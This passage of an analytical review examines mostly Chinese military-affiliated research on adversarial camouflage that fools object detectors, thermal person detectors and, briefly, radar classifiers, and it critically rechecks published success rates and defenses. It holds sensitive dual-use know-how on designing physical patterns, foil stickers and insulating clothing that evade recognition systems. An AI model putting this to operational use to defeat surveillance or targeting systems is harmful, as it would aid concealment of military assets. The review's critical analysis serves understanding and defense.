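where $T_{D2P}$ is whatever printing or painting does to the pattern, and $T_{P2D}$ is whatever the light, the angle and the camera do to it afterward. Nobody has an exact expression for either, so researchers imitate them. While searching for a pattern, they vary the angle, distance, brightness and noise at random and look for the pattern that works best on average. The result is usually bold, because faint changes don't survive. It is also only good on average. A camouflage with a 60% success rate may work every time from the left and hardly ever from behind, and a drone that circles the vehicle will eventually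 be behind it.

### Two patterns on toy cars

Two studies from 2021 used the same simulated images and the same four detectors, which makes their results unusually easy to compare directly. For *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) at Beihang placed a car at 155 points in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and took 100 pictures at each, keeping 3,000 for testing. Their method, DAS, exploits the fact that different networks tend to rely on the same parts of an object. A pattern that shifts one network's attention away from the car should therefore also work on networks the attacker has never seen. The team started from an ordinary picture, such as a smiley-face sticker, and preserved its outlines so that the result could pass for decoration.

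In *FCA*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) objected that DAS covers only a car's roof, hood and doors, so little of the camouflage is visible from some camera angles. Their Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA) covers the whole car except the windows, tires and lights. Seven of the eight authors list the Defense Innovation Institute of the Academy of Military Science as their affiliation, which puts the study in the closest grade of defense link.

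Both groups then printed their patterns, stuck them on a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone. The Academy's team included the DAS pattern in its own toy-car test. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which each detector still found the car:

| Detector | Rendered: plain | Rendered: DAS | Rendered: FCA | Toy: plain | Toy: DAS | Toy: FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92.1 | 72.6 | 32.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.3 |
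| Faster R-CNN | 86.0 | 62.1 | 34.0 | 88.9 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| SSD | 81.5 | 65.8 | 28.7 | 78.5 | 52.1 | 29.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.2 | 70.2 | 30.8 | 96.5 | 68.1 | 29.2 |

On average, FCA reduced detection by about 56 percentage points in the renderings and 54 on the toy car, but the difference between the two settings varied widely by detector. The reduction shrank from 60 points to 35 against YOLOv5 and grew from 58 to 67 against Mask R-CNN. A tester therefore can't predict a physical result by subtracting a fixed allowance from the digital one.

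The Beihang group's DAS is a rare case of a method tested twice on toy cars, once by its own developers and once by the Academy. In Beihang's test, DAS reduced detection by 8 percentage points on YOLOv5, 24 on Faster R-CNN, 34 on SSD and 39 on Mask R-CNN. In the Academy's test, the drops were 0, 24, 26 and 28, so three of the four were smaller. This may be because the printers, phones, distances and backgrounds differed, and because a team has less reason to optimize a rival's pattern. The difference in results for the plain toy car is more worrying. Faster R-CNN detected it in 68% of Beihang's photographs and 89% of the Academy's, a 21-point gap without any camouflage that is nearly as large as the effect of DAS on the same detector.

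Low baselines also distort the results for classifiers. In the renderings, DAS lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-152 network from 73.5% to 32.5%, a drop of 41 points. Final accuracy on the toy car was even lower, at 29.9%, but the network had recognized the unpainted toy only 41.7% of the time, so the drop was about 12 points.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues also varied the distance. They used renderings on a plain background, with YOLOv5 as the detector. Their success rate counts only pictures in which the detector found the unpainted car. It is at or near 100% at the two shortest distances and between 69% and 92% at a distance of 10 (they give no unit). At 20, it returns to 100% from seven of eight directions.

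The camouflage probably appears to work better from farther away because the detector rarely found even the plain car at that range. Each figure comes from 90 pictures. One of the rates at distance 15 is 80.85%, which can only be 38 out of 47, so the detector had already missed the unpainted car in the other 43. At distance 20, the only rate below 100% is 87.5%, which 7 out of 8 would give.

### Adv-Camou and the printed car

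*Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2024) presents Adv-Camou, a method for the harder task of making a classifier give a jeep a specific wrong label, either "tractor" or "traffic light". Duan teaches at the Army Military Transportation University, and the corresponding author, Pan Zhisong, is a professor at the Army Engineering University, so this work also comes from PLA institutions.

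They chose a targeted attack because an untargeted test would count the classifiers' ordinary errors as successes. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which divides cars into so many types that a classifier can easily confuse one with another. Because ImageNet contains real pictures, the classifiers may also make random errors on simulated ones. Such errors would seldom lead a classifier to label a jeep as a traffic light.

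The simulated scene is a city street built in the Unity game engine, with buildings, road signs and trees. For each pattern, the group took 120 pictures from freely chosen angles in bright light and 120 in dim light. The classifiers recognized the unpainted jeep every time. For comparison, the group covered the jeep with copies of two known adversarial patches, RP2 and Adv-Patch, and with an ordinary picture of the target class. Averaged over four classifiers and both light levels, the targeted success rates were:

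| Pattern on the jeep | Labeled "tractor" | Labeled "traffic light" | Both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture of the target | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| RP2 patches | 27.9% | 1.4% | 14.6% |
| Adv-Patch patches | 31.0% | 7.3% | 19.1% |
| Adv-Camou | 61.9% | 27.9% | 44.9% |

Adv-Camou leads the best patch texture by almost 26 points, which supports the claimed gain of over 25. Duan and colleagues also write that it outperforms DAS, but DAS averages 47.1% in the same table. The comparison favors DAS, because any wrong label counted as a success for DAS, but the figures still don't show that Adv-Camou is better.

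Lighting had a large effect, though not always in the same direction. DenseNet-169, a classifier not used to design the camouflage, labeled the jeep a tractor in 71.7% of the bright pictures and 15.8% of the dim ones. With the traffic-light pattern, another classifier's rate rose from 21.7% in bright light to 58.3% in dim light. Duan and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training photos, since people mostly photograph tractors by day and often photograph traffic lights at night. If so, the best time of day for a given camouflage depends on the enemy's training photos, which the camouflage's designers haven't seen. Researchers are still working on the lighting problem, and *R-PGA* (2026) uses a relightable 3D representation to design its camouflage.

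The commercial test was a black-box attack on Clarifai, an image-recognition service. Of 100 simulated pictures of the jeep with the tractor pattern, Clarifai labeled 42 as tractors with high confidence.

The result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because the test used 100 pictures, and the group reported no result for the harder traffic-light target. Clarifai's confidence scores also do not add up to one, so a picture that scores high for "tractor" may also score high for "jeep".

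For the physical test, the group 3D-printed the car with the tractor pattern, put it on a turntable and filmed five videos with a phone under different lighting. The classifier labeled the car a tractor in 1,410 of 2,122 frames, or 66%, with rates for individual videos between 58% and 72%. (The paper gives the total as 2,126, but the counts for the five videos add up to 2,122.) Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so the test is closer to five independent trials than to two thousand.

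The classifier in these videos, Inception-v3, was one of the four networks the group had used to build the pattern, so the 66% is a white-box figure. It is also for the easier of the two targets. In the simulated scene, the figure for the same classifier and target was 82%, which suggests a loss of about 16 points between the rendering and the printed model. The group did not report results for the printed car against a classifier that was not used in the design, which is the case that matters most to an army.

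### The launch-vehicle academy's patch test

Yang and colleagues at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology wanted to protect high-value targets from reconnaissance AI. They use "deception" to mean causing any wrong label and "camouflage" to mean causing a chosen wrong label. They chose "civilian car" as the false label for the 20 military and aviation classes in the "Huiyan Action" contest images.

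The researchers built patches against two common networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and tested every patch on a joint classifier made from both. The best patch came from VGG-16 and reduced the joint classifier's accuracy from 95.7% to 6.0%. Half of this test was white-box, because the joint classifier contained the same network used to design the patch.

The patch that Yang and colleagues tested is also less practical than the word "patch" suggests. It is a circle that covers up to 60% of the image, and the software adds it to the picture instead of replacing what lies beneath, like tinted glass. It can change each color value by up to 60, about a quarter of the range if the values run from 0 to 255. A circle that large will often extend onto the sky, sea or road behind the target, which a camouflage crew cannot paint. Yang and colleagues did not print or photograph any of their patches.

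Smaller patches still caused many errors but produced almost no disguise. These are the results for VGG-16 patches at the strongest setting:

| Share of image covered | Labeled correctly | Labeled "civilian car" | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42.7% | 0.2% | 0.575 |
| 20% | 35.3% | 1.7% | 0.567 |
| 30% | 27.7% | 6.2% | 0.574 |
| 40% | 16.5% | 19.7% | 0.621 |
| 50% | 9.2% | 35.9% | 0.676 |
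| 60% | 6.0% | 42.5% | 0.701 |

The text of the paper gives 38.2% as the share that passed as civilian cars with the largest patch, while its tables imply 42.5%. The composite score shows which is more likely. It averages two things, the success of the attack and the faintness of the change:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(1-\beta)(1-A_a) + \beta(1-A_t) + (1-D)\Big]$$

Here $A_a$ is the accuracy after the attack, $1-A_t$ is the share labeled as civilian cars, and $D$ measures how much the patch distorts the image. The weight $\beta$ is 0.5, so deception and disguise count equally. With the table's values, the score is ½ × (0.5 × 0.940 + 0.5 × 0.425 + 0.718) = 0.700, which matches the printed 0.701 apart from rounding. Replacing 42.5% with the text's 38.2% would give 0.690, so 42.5% is probably right, and the figure in the text may be left over from an earlier run.

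The formula gives a score of 0.511 to a patch that changes nothing, with no distortion, accuracy still at 95.7% and no targets disguised, so a score of 0.701 can't be read as 70%. Several of the ResNet-50 patches caused errors but still scored below 0.511, the lowest at 0.467. The useful part of the scale starts at about 0.51, and even there a faint patch that achieves little can outscore a visible one that achieves more.

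The faintest and smallest VGG-16 patch reduced the joint classifier's accuracy to 48.1%, almost exactly half of 95.7%, and enlarging it made hardly any difference. This would be expected if the patch always fooled VGG-16 and never fooled ResNet-50, and the joint figure was the average of the two networks' accuracies. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they combined the networks, so this is only a guess. If it is correct, the faint patches did not transfer to ResNet-50 at all, but the strongest one did, because an average accuracy of 6% means ResNet-50's accuracy was at most 12%.

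"Civilian car" is an odd label for some targets. The contest classes include amphibious assault ships, and an operator who can see open water will be suspicious if the recognizer reports a civilian car there.

### Aircraft and ships from above

In another digital test in the same paper, Yang and colleagues applied much smaller patches, under 2% of the area of the detection box, to satellite and aerial pictures from a public ship collection, HRSC2016. The share of ships that a YOLOv5 detector found fell from 33.7% to 16.2%. The relative drop is large, but the detector missed two-thirds of the ships even without patches, so it was a poor stand-in for a working surveillance system.

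Aircraft have received more thorough treatment at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, another of the Seven Sons. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, trained ten detectors on aerial images and attacked them with patches either on the aircraft or just beside it. They scored each detector by average precision and set its result on clean images to 100%. They also tried a patch of random noise, to separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering part of the aircraft. The table shows white-box results for six of the ten:

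| Detector | Random noise on aircraft | Patch on aircraft | Patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

The abstract reports a drop of up to 87.86 points, which is the gap between the noise patch and the designed patch on YOLOv2. Subtracting the effect of noise was right, but YOLOv2 is the oldest YOLO detector in the test and the weakest against the patch. The same comparison on YOLOv5x gives 23 points.

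Patches beside the aircraft worked better than patches on it against seven of the ten detectors, so an airfield's defender need not attach anything to the aircraft. This works because detectors also use an object's surroundings as evidence. Two follow-up studies, *CBA* (2023) and *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023), extended the approach by placing the pattern on the ground around the target. The second found that patterns work better when they are larger or closer to the target. Such patterns protect only parked aircraft, and a large, bright one on the apron draws a human analyst's attention.

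Lian, Mei and colleagues also ran scaled-down physical trials, which they describe as successful. Foreign work with real vehicles gives some reason for caution about the patches placed beside the target. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which printed patches on or near objects lowered an aerial detector's confidence by widely varying amounts, from 25% to 85%.

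In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared patch placements in a white-box test at Incheon National University in South Korea. They printed a patch of about 119 by 84 centimeters for a car's roof and strips over three meters long for the ground around it. In the digital test, the strips worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 85.5%. Outdoors, the roof patch worked best, cutting confidence by 66% to 80%. Woo and Lee attribute the outdoor result to the roof patch being more consistently visible.

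The two designs ranked in the opposite order in the digital and parking lot tests, so a developer who chose between them using digital results would have built the less effective one. Woo and Lee also found that simulating weather during the design stage did not necessarily help, so adding more simulated conditions does not reliably prevent the loss of effectiveness in physical tests.

### PADetBench and the random-noise control

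Lian later led PADetBench, a joint project of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Northwestern Polytechnical University. The group had reviewed more than forty attack methods and found that most authors compared them under different light and from different angles. Outdoor tests cannot repeat the same sunlight for 23 attacks, so the group moved the comparison into the CARLA simulator. PADetBench tests each attack on a vehicle or pedestrian with the same ten weather conditions, eight directions, five distances, two camera elevations and three locations. The benchmark includes 48 detectors.

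For vehicles, the strongest attack, ACTIVE, has a success rate above 70% against some detectors, while some other attacks never reach 20%. Attacks on pedestrian detectors mostly stay below 20%, and some have negative success rates, meaning the detector found the person more easily with the pattern than without it.

The results for a vehicle covered in random noise are the most informative. Faster R-CNN's average precision falls from 77.2% on the plain vehicle to 37.5% with random noise and 14.1% with ACTIVE, so noise with no adversarial design causes nearly two-thirds of the drop that ACTIVE does. On the newer YOLOv8, random noise lowers average precision from 92.9% to 79.1%, and only two of the eight designed camouflages lower it further.

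Neither the Beihang group nor the Academy's team photographed a toy car covered in a random pattern, so any busy paint job might have caused some of the drop in Faster R-CNN's performance. They did photograph rival patterns under the same conditions, and FCA outperformed them all, so its design must account for some of its success, though how much is unknown.

Lian, Pan and colleagues found that the attacks were less effective than their inventors had reported, and suggest newer detectors and harsher conditions as explanations. To test the effect of conditions, they removed rain, snow, fog, night and long distances for several attacks on YOLOv7, and the attacks became more effective. The published success rates therefore depend partly on good weather and short range. The simulator may still overstate the attacks' effectiveness, because the patterns are loaded as image files and skip the printing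 step.

It is less clear whether newer detectors are generally harder to fool. *ComplicitSplat* (2025), which tests camouflage that appears only from chosen viewpoints, reports attack success rates from 11% to 100% depending on the detector and condition. On its car scene, the older YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 were harder to fool than YOLOv8 and YOLOv11.

### Objections and what researchers have done about them

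Most of the physical evidence comes from a few small cars. Duan and colleagues tested Adv-Camou on other shapes by wrapping its patterns around a shipping container and a drum in simulation. The traffic-light pattern worked 28% of the time on the jeep, 56% on the container and 58% on the drum. They think it worked less often on the jeep because the wheels make it resemble a tractor rather than a traffic light. These results show that the method is not limited to cars, but also that a result for one shape is a poor guide to another. None of these groups has published a physical success rate for a tank or a howitzer.

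A more serious problem is that nearly all the detectors and classifiers used in these experiments are public, and most were trained on everyday photographs, whereas an enemy's recognizer will have been trained on military imagery that the camouflage designer has never seen. Researchers have responded by designing camouflage against several networks at once, hoping that a pattern that fools all of them will also fool an unfamiliar one.

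Yan, Xiang and colleagues at Wuhan University refined this approach in *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection* (2026). Their method adjusts each detector's weight throughout the design so that detectors that are easy to fool don't dominate. They worked mainly on hiding people. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, six detectors scored between 2% and 15% with their patch, compared with 61% to 74% with a plain gray patch. The real patch kept much of this effect in videos, where the scores were between 17% and 35%. On cars, the method improved on DAS by only 0.5 to 8 points.

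Yan and colleagues also tested three published defenses, which is unusual in this literature. The best result on Faster R-CNN raised the detector's score from 15% to 25%. Defenders would need a much larger improvement, but the test used pedestrians and provides little evidence about a military system hardened for its own targets.

Among these experiments, only an online survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues used human observers. It showed 106 people pictures of camouflaged cars. DAS received a naturalness rating of 60.4%, against 39.6% to 43.4% for three other patterns. A smiley face may look natural on a car in a city street, but not on a self-propelled gun in a field. The participants also only judged appearance, whereas an image analyst has to find hidden vehicles. Duan and colleagues placed no limit on how conspicuous their pattern could be, arguing that people recognize objects by shape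 and hardly by texture. If so, a person watching the drone's video would still recognize the jeep.

A drone also records many frames. If each frame had an independent 66% chance of fooling the classifier, the chance of fooling it ten times in a row would be under 2%. The true figure is higher because frames are not independent, and a pattern that works from one angle will probably keep working until the angle changes. A system that combines labels over time would still have many chances to detect conflicting labels.

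None of these tests paired the camera with a second sensor. Paint that confuses a camera does not necessarily change a vehicle's heat or radar echo, so some researchers have also designed patterns for thermal cameras.

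## Experiments on infrared and thermal detectors

Most of the painted and printed patterns described so far would have little effect on a thermal camera. Researchers at Tsinghua, Beihang and NUDT have attacked thermal detectors with light bulbs, insulating clothing, foil stickers and a patch whose pattern changes electronically. Almost all of their targets were pedestrians and cars a few meters from the camera.

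### What a thermal camera records

An ordinary camera records light that objects reflect. A thermal camera records infrared radiation, much of which the objects emit themselves, and shows it as a gray image in which warmer surfaces usually look brighter. How much radiation leaves a surface depends on its temperature and on its emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that describes how readily it gives off heat radiation. A surface that emits little also reflects more of the radiation from its surroundings. For an opaque surface, the total is

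$$M = e\,\sigma T^4 + (1-e)\,\sigma T_s^4,$$

where $e$ is the emissivity, $T$ the temperature of the surface and $T_s$ that of its surroundings (both in kelvins), and $\sigma$ a physical constant.

Ink changes how a surface reflects visible light but barely changes its temperature or infrared emissivity, so a printed pattern nearly disappears in a thermal image. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), a study of infrared patches, concludes that hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce attacks that rely on visible texture. An attacker has to change the surface's apparent temperature by heating or insulating it, or by covering it with a material of different emissivity.

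The second method can have a large effect. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an emissivity of about 0.1 for aluminum and 0.8 for the surface of a car. If a car's hood and a piece of foil on it are both at 40°C and the surroundings are at 25°C, the formula gives an apparent temperature of about 37°C for the hood and 27°C for the foil. If the surroundings were also at 40°C, the emissivity would cancel out and the foil would be indistinguishable from the hood.

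### Light bulbs and insulating clothing

Xiaopei Zhu is the first author of all four Tsinghua studies in this section. The earliest, *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li et al., 2021), began with a patch optimized pixel by pixel. The patch worked digitally, but it was full of fine gray noise that nobody could reproduce as heat. A small bulb makes a round warm spot that fades smoothly toward its edge, so the group optimized only the positions of 22 such spots and built the resulting pattern as a board for a person to hold.

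They measured the damage in average precision (AP). A detector gives every box it draws a confidence score, and the user sets a threshold below which it reports nothing. Precision is the share of reported boxes that contain a real person, and recall is the share of real people that the detector reports. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

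$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

A detector that finds everyone without false alarms has an AP of 100%. If it finds half the people without false alarms and misses the rest at every threshold, its AP is 50%.

The target was YOLOv3, retrained on thermal street images from the camera maker FLIR. For the physical test, the group recorded 20 videos, half of them indoors, of several people walking 3 to 15 meters from the camera.

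Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, replaced the board with clothing that carries insulating pieces in a pattern like a QR code. The pattern repeats, so a camera sees a usable part of it from any side. Five volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 meters from the camera in 120 indoor and outdoor videos. The detector was again YOLOv3, and both studies included control conditions:

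| What the person held or wore | Fall in AP, digital (points) | Fall in AP, physical (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Board with bulbs | 64.1 | 34.5 |
| Blank board | 29.7 | 14.9 |
| Clothing with designed pattern | 87.7 | 64.6 |
| Clothing with random pattern | 57.9 | 28.3 |
| Fully insulated clothing | 30.1 | 22.8 |
| Ordinary clothing | – | 4.0 |

Both groups treated the detector's own output on unaltered images as the correct answer, so the drops in AP in the digital tests start from 100% by definition. Measured against human labels, the detector's AP on those images was about 85%.

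A blank board achieved more than 40% of the bulb board's effect by covering part of the body. The clothing controls are more surprising, because full insulation blocks the most heat but had less effect than a random pattern. A dark silhouette with a warm head is probably still recognizable as a person, whereas a patchwork of warm and cold areas breaks up the shape the network has learned. If so, patterned clothing would be much less useful against a human watching the screen, or against an older missile seeker that steers toward the hottest point.

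### Beihang's patches

In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), Wei, Yu and Huang of Beihang made a patch from one insulating material and used a computer to choose its outline and position on the body. In the digital test, the patch reduced YOLOv3's AP from 100% to 12.05% on images the group had selected because the detector performed well on them. In the physical test, the detector missed the pedestrian in 94.7% of frames at 4 meters and 77.3% at 6 meters. The group tested each setting with a 20-second video of about 200 frames, in which the person hardly moved, and did not report AP for the physical test.

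The Beihang group reports that its patch did slightly better than the Tsinghua clothing, which reduced AP to 12.30%, and much better than the bulbs, which reduced it to 35.88%. Those two figures are exactly 100 minus the drops in AP that the Tsinghua group had published, so the Beihang group probably copied them from the Tsinghua papers. The test images in those papers were selected differently, so a lead of a quarter of a point over the clothing is no evidence that the patch works better.

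Zhu, Liu and colleagues also found a more basic difference when they checked the Beihang code. It designs a new patch for every image, whereas clothing needs one pattern that works in all of them, because a soldier cannot change patches whenever the camera moves. When they adapted the Beihang method to produce a single pattern for a simulated car, Faster R-CNN missed the car in 15.0% of images, fewer than the 18.3% it missed with randomly shaped stickers. As rivals, they may not have adapted the method as well as possible, but the gap is too large to ignore.

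The same Beihang team then attacked visible and thermal cameras together in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Both cameras record the outline of a white insulating patch, whereas color patterns don't show up in infrared and heat patterns don't show up in visible light. The team searched for outlines that fooled two separate YOLOv3 detectors, one for each camera. The black-box search used only the detectors' confidence scores, but it tried 30 candidate shapes per round for up to 200 rounds on each image. An attacker targeting an enemy's camera would have to run such a search on a substitute.

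On 120 selected pairs of images, average precision fell by 94.3 points for the visible detector and 88.3 for the thermal one. Both detectors missed the person in 83.3% of the pairs. In the physical test, the joint success rate was 73.5% at 4 meters and 71.0% at 6 meters. It fell to 57.0% outdoors and to 46.5% when the person stood at a 30-degree angle to the camera. A version designed for several angles did about 30 points better on average. In simulation, moving the patch by five pixels cut the success rate of a simpler version from 73.3% to 55.0%.

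### Stickers on real cars

Both Beihang papers also report success rates above 80% on vehicles, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues point out that these were model cars without engines. They put aluminum stickers on two full-size Mercedes sedans, one black and one white, and filmed them in surface and underground parking lots on a sunny day at about 25°C. The 30 videos yielded 3,688 images from various angles and distances. With the engines running, Faster R-CNN missed the cars in 91.5% of the images, compared with 6.2% for randomly shaped stickers and 0.7% for bare cars. In digital tests at simulated distances of 1 to 8 meters, the success rate was 96.3%. They did not report the drop in AP for either test.

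The group had first tried the stickers on 1:24 model cars warmed with hot water. The success rate was 84.9%, but the detector also missed 19.1% of the bare model cars and 35.4% of those with random stickers. The model cars were thus much harder to recognize than real cars, which is a reason to be wary of toy-car results for ordinary cameras too.

Success rates from different groups are hard to compare because the groups used different confidence thresholds for counting a detection. The threshold was 0.5 for the Beihang infrared patch, 0.6 for the car stickers and 0.7 for the joint visible and thermal patch. A higher threshold produces more missed detections, which makes any attack look more successful. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) criticizes the field's inconsistent test methods and proposes a standard set of metrics.

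### A PLA study, and the missing military targets

*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a thermal patch meant to improve the battlefield survivability of military assets, but tests it only on pedestrians, mostly at 2 to 8 meters. Eleven of the paper's 13 authors are at NUDT, which helped fund the work.

In the digital test, their pattern reduced YOLOv5's AP from about 98% to 37.8%. It was much less effective against the newer YOLOv8, where the AP was 77.2% and the attack success rate was only 24.0%. Chen and colleagues also tested the Beihang infrared patch, which had a success rate of 93.6% in its inventors' digital test and 23.7% in this one.

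The novelty is a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes with a small voltage, so that the wearer can switch from a pattern for vegetation to one for city streets. For comparison, the group made fixed patches from foil and tape. The physical success rates were:

| Patch | Among vegetation | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general pattern | 82.4% | 52.8% |
| Fixed, vegetation pattern | 91.2% | 31.0% |
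| Fixed, city pattern | 68.6% | 80.4% |
| Switchable, vegetation pattern | 82.4% | 41.7% |
| Switchable, city pattern | 68.6% | 56.3% |

Switching to the right pattern gains about 14 points over staying with the wrong one. But the switchable panel is no better than the fixed general patch among vegetation and only 3.5 points better in the city. The abstract gives the panel's rate as up to 91.55%, but the highest rate for it in the tables is 82.35%. The panel's coarse grid may limit its performance, as may the small contrast between its cells, which differ by only 2 to 3°C in apparent temperature.

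A limited search, mostly of English-language preprints, found no Chinese experiment with a physical thermal attack on an aircraft, ship, armored vehicle or missile seeker, and none by a defense firm. Chinese-language journals and classified reports may contain some. The closest Chinese work is *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework* (2023), by Liu, Chen and colleagues at Dalian University of Technology. They trained detectors of small, distant targets on the most damaging image corruptions, but did not place anything on a physical target.

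Researchers elsewhere have studied military-style targets in digital form. At West Virginia University, Osahor and Nasrabadi made faint changes to infrared images so that a detector missed targets an expert could still see (*Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, 2021). *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) cites Edwards and Rawat's study of attacks on ship detection in thermal images.

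Results for pedestrians and cars are weak evidence about tanks, partly because a tank's heat is distributed differently. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-heated surfaces as cues for recognizing a camouflaged vehicle. A patch on the hull does not change how the exhaust and tracks appear in infrared, and the exhaust heats any patch placed near it.

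The number of pixels on the target also matters. The camera that took FLIR's street images has 640 pixels across a 45-degree view, so a person 1.75 meters tall is about 170 pixels high at 8 meters. At one kilometer, a seven-meter tank would be about five pixels long, too few to show any pattern. A telephoto lens with a view of about 1.5 degrees would make the tank about 170 pixels long, but haze and vibration would still blur the pattern. Satellite images of ships have the same problem. *SMPISD-MTPNet* (2024), a Chinese study of infrared ship detection, notes that long-range images have low resolution and lack detail.

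It is also uncertain whether the patch designed by Chen and colleagues would work against missile seekers. They designed it for wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometers and name the band from 3 to 5 micrometers, which many seekers use, as a limitation.

### Weather, heat, range and combined sensors

The best evidence on changing conditions comes from a second Tsinghua clothing study, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study hid the insulating pieces inside an ordinary-looking coat and tested it on eight volunteers against the newer YOLOv9. Its authors include Zhu Jun, whose group You Zheng connected with a military AI project. At 3, 5 and 7 meters, the coat had a success rate of 80.1% indoors and 76.9% outdoors, not far below the 86.4% in digital tests. Randomly placed pieces had success rates of 26.5% indoors and 23.0%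 outdoors.

Weather made little difference, with success rates of 78.1% in sunshine, 75.8% under cloud and 74.6% in fog. The group did not report results for rain or snow. Heat is a bigger problem because the insulating pieces approach body temperature above about 30°C and the pattern fades. The group gave no success rate for hot days. When a standing volunteer crossed their arms over their chest, the rate fell from 81.1% to 60.8%.

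The two groups' results differ on how much the background matters. The Tsinghua coat did almost equally well on city roads and hillsides, while NUDT's general patch lost 30 points between vegetation and the city. The detection thresholds may partly explain this difference. NUDT set its threshold at 0.3 and Tsinghua at 0.7, so a person detected with a confidence of 0.5 counts as hidden in Tsinghua's tests but as detected in NUDT's.

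The stickers' success rate depended little on engine heat, falling only from 91.5% to 88.4% after the Mercedes engines had been off for an hour. But an hour on a sunny day is a mild test. By the formula above, foil on a car that had cooled overnight to the temperature of its surroundings would lose its contrast.

The attacks weaken with distance. The effectiveness of the 2022 clothing declined faster beyond 7 meters, and that of the 2026 coat beyond 8 meters, because the pattern became too small in the image. Chen and colleagues write that their patch performed consistently beyond 15 meters but give no success rates for that distance.

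Systems can combine visible and thermal images at three stages. Early fusion merges the images before the network analyzes them, mid-fusion merges the features the network extracts from each, and late fusion merges the finished detections. The Beihang experiment used two independent detectors, so it tested none of these. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tests all three, as well as independent detectors, both digitally and physically. It places the visible and thermal patterns on separate areas of the clothing and reports that one garment can attack several kinds of fusion. Combining an ordinary camera with a thermal one therefore does not guarantee protection against these attacks, at least when detecting people. None of these experiments included radar.

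### Defenses

The attackers also tested defenses, all of them digitally. The table shows the best result in each study:

| Attack | Measure | Without defense | With the best defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 2022 | AP (higher is safer) | 12.3% | 36.8% |
| Infrared patch | Attack success rate | 93.6% | 64.6% |
| Visible and thermal patch | Attack success rate | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Car stickers | Attack success rate | 96.3% | 88.8% |
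| Coat, 2026 | Attack success rate | 86.4% | 75.1% |

Adversarial training was the best defense against both Beihang patches and the 2026 coat. In the coat study, Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested the defended detector with the pattern they had designed against the undefended one, so the attack was not adaptive. A pattern designed against the defended detector would probably do better. The team limited adversarial images to one in ten training images because a larger share lowered AP on ordinary images by more than 10%.

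Researchers who set out to build a defense report better results. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) trains a detector on images with random patches to detect both the patches and the people. Its AP was 98.1% on clean images and 91.3% against patches with optimized shapes and positions. Zhu, Huang and colleagues also trained a detector with random patches, but this reduced their coat's success rate by only 9.2 points.

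The different measures may explain some of this gap. A person detected with low confidence still counts toward AP, but in the coat study anyone below 0.7 counts as missed. Teaching the detector to recognize the patch may help too, because a strange cold shape on a warm body is evidence that someone is trying to hide. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) also tailors its defense to infrared by building the physics of heat radiation into adversarial training. It argues that methods designed for color images leave thermal detectors insufficiently robust.

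## Experiments on radar and radio-signal recognition

Most of the main Chinese studies of attacks on radar and radio recognition come from military authors at NUDT, the Information Engineering University and the Army Engineering University. Nearly all the studies altered recorded data on a computer. *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulates attacks on radar images, notes that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack physically.

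### What the classifiers receive

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) on an aircraft or satellite sends pulses as it moves past a scene and combines the echoes into an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. Metal corners appear as bright dots. A grain called speckle covers the image because echoes from neighboring surfaces reinforce or cancel each other. A classifier usually receives a small cutout around one target and labels it as a type of vehicle or ship.

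The standard test set is MSTAR, released by DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It contains images of ten vehicle types, mostly Soviet designs, at a resolution of 0.3 meters. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), NUDT's second review of the subject, cites a network with only five layers that recognizes over 99% of the images. But MSTAR is an easy test, because the vehicles stand still in the center of the picture and the radar points down at nearly the same angle in the training images (17 degrees) and the test images (15 degrees). The review also cites a finding that networks base much of their decision on the background.

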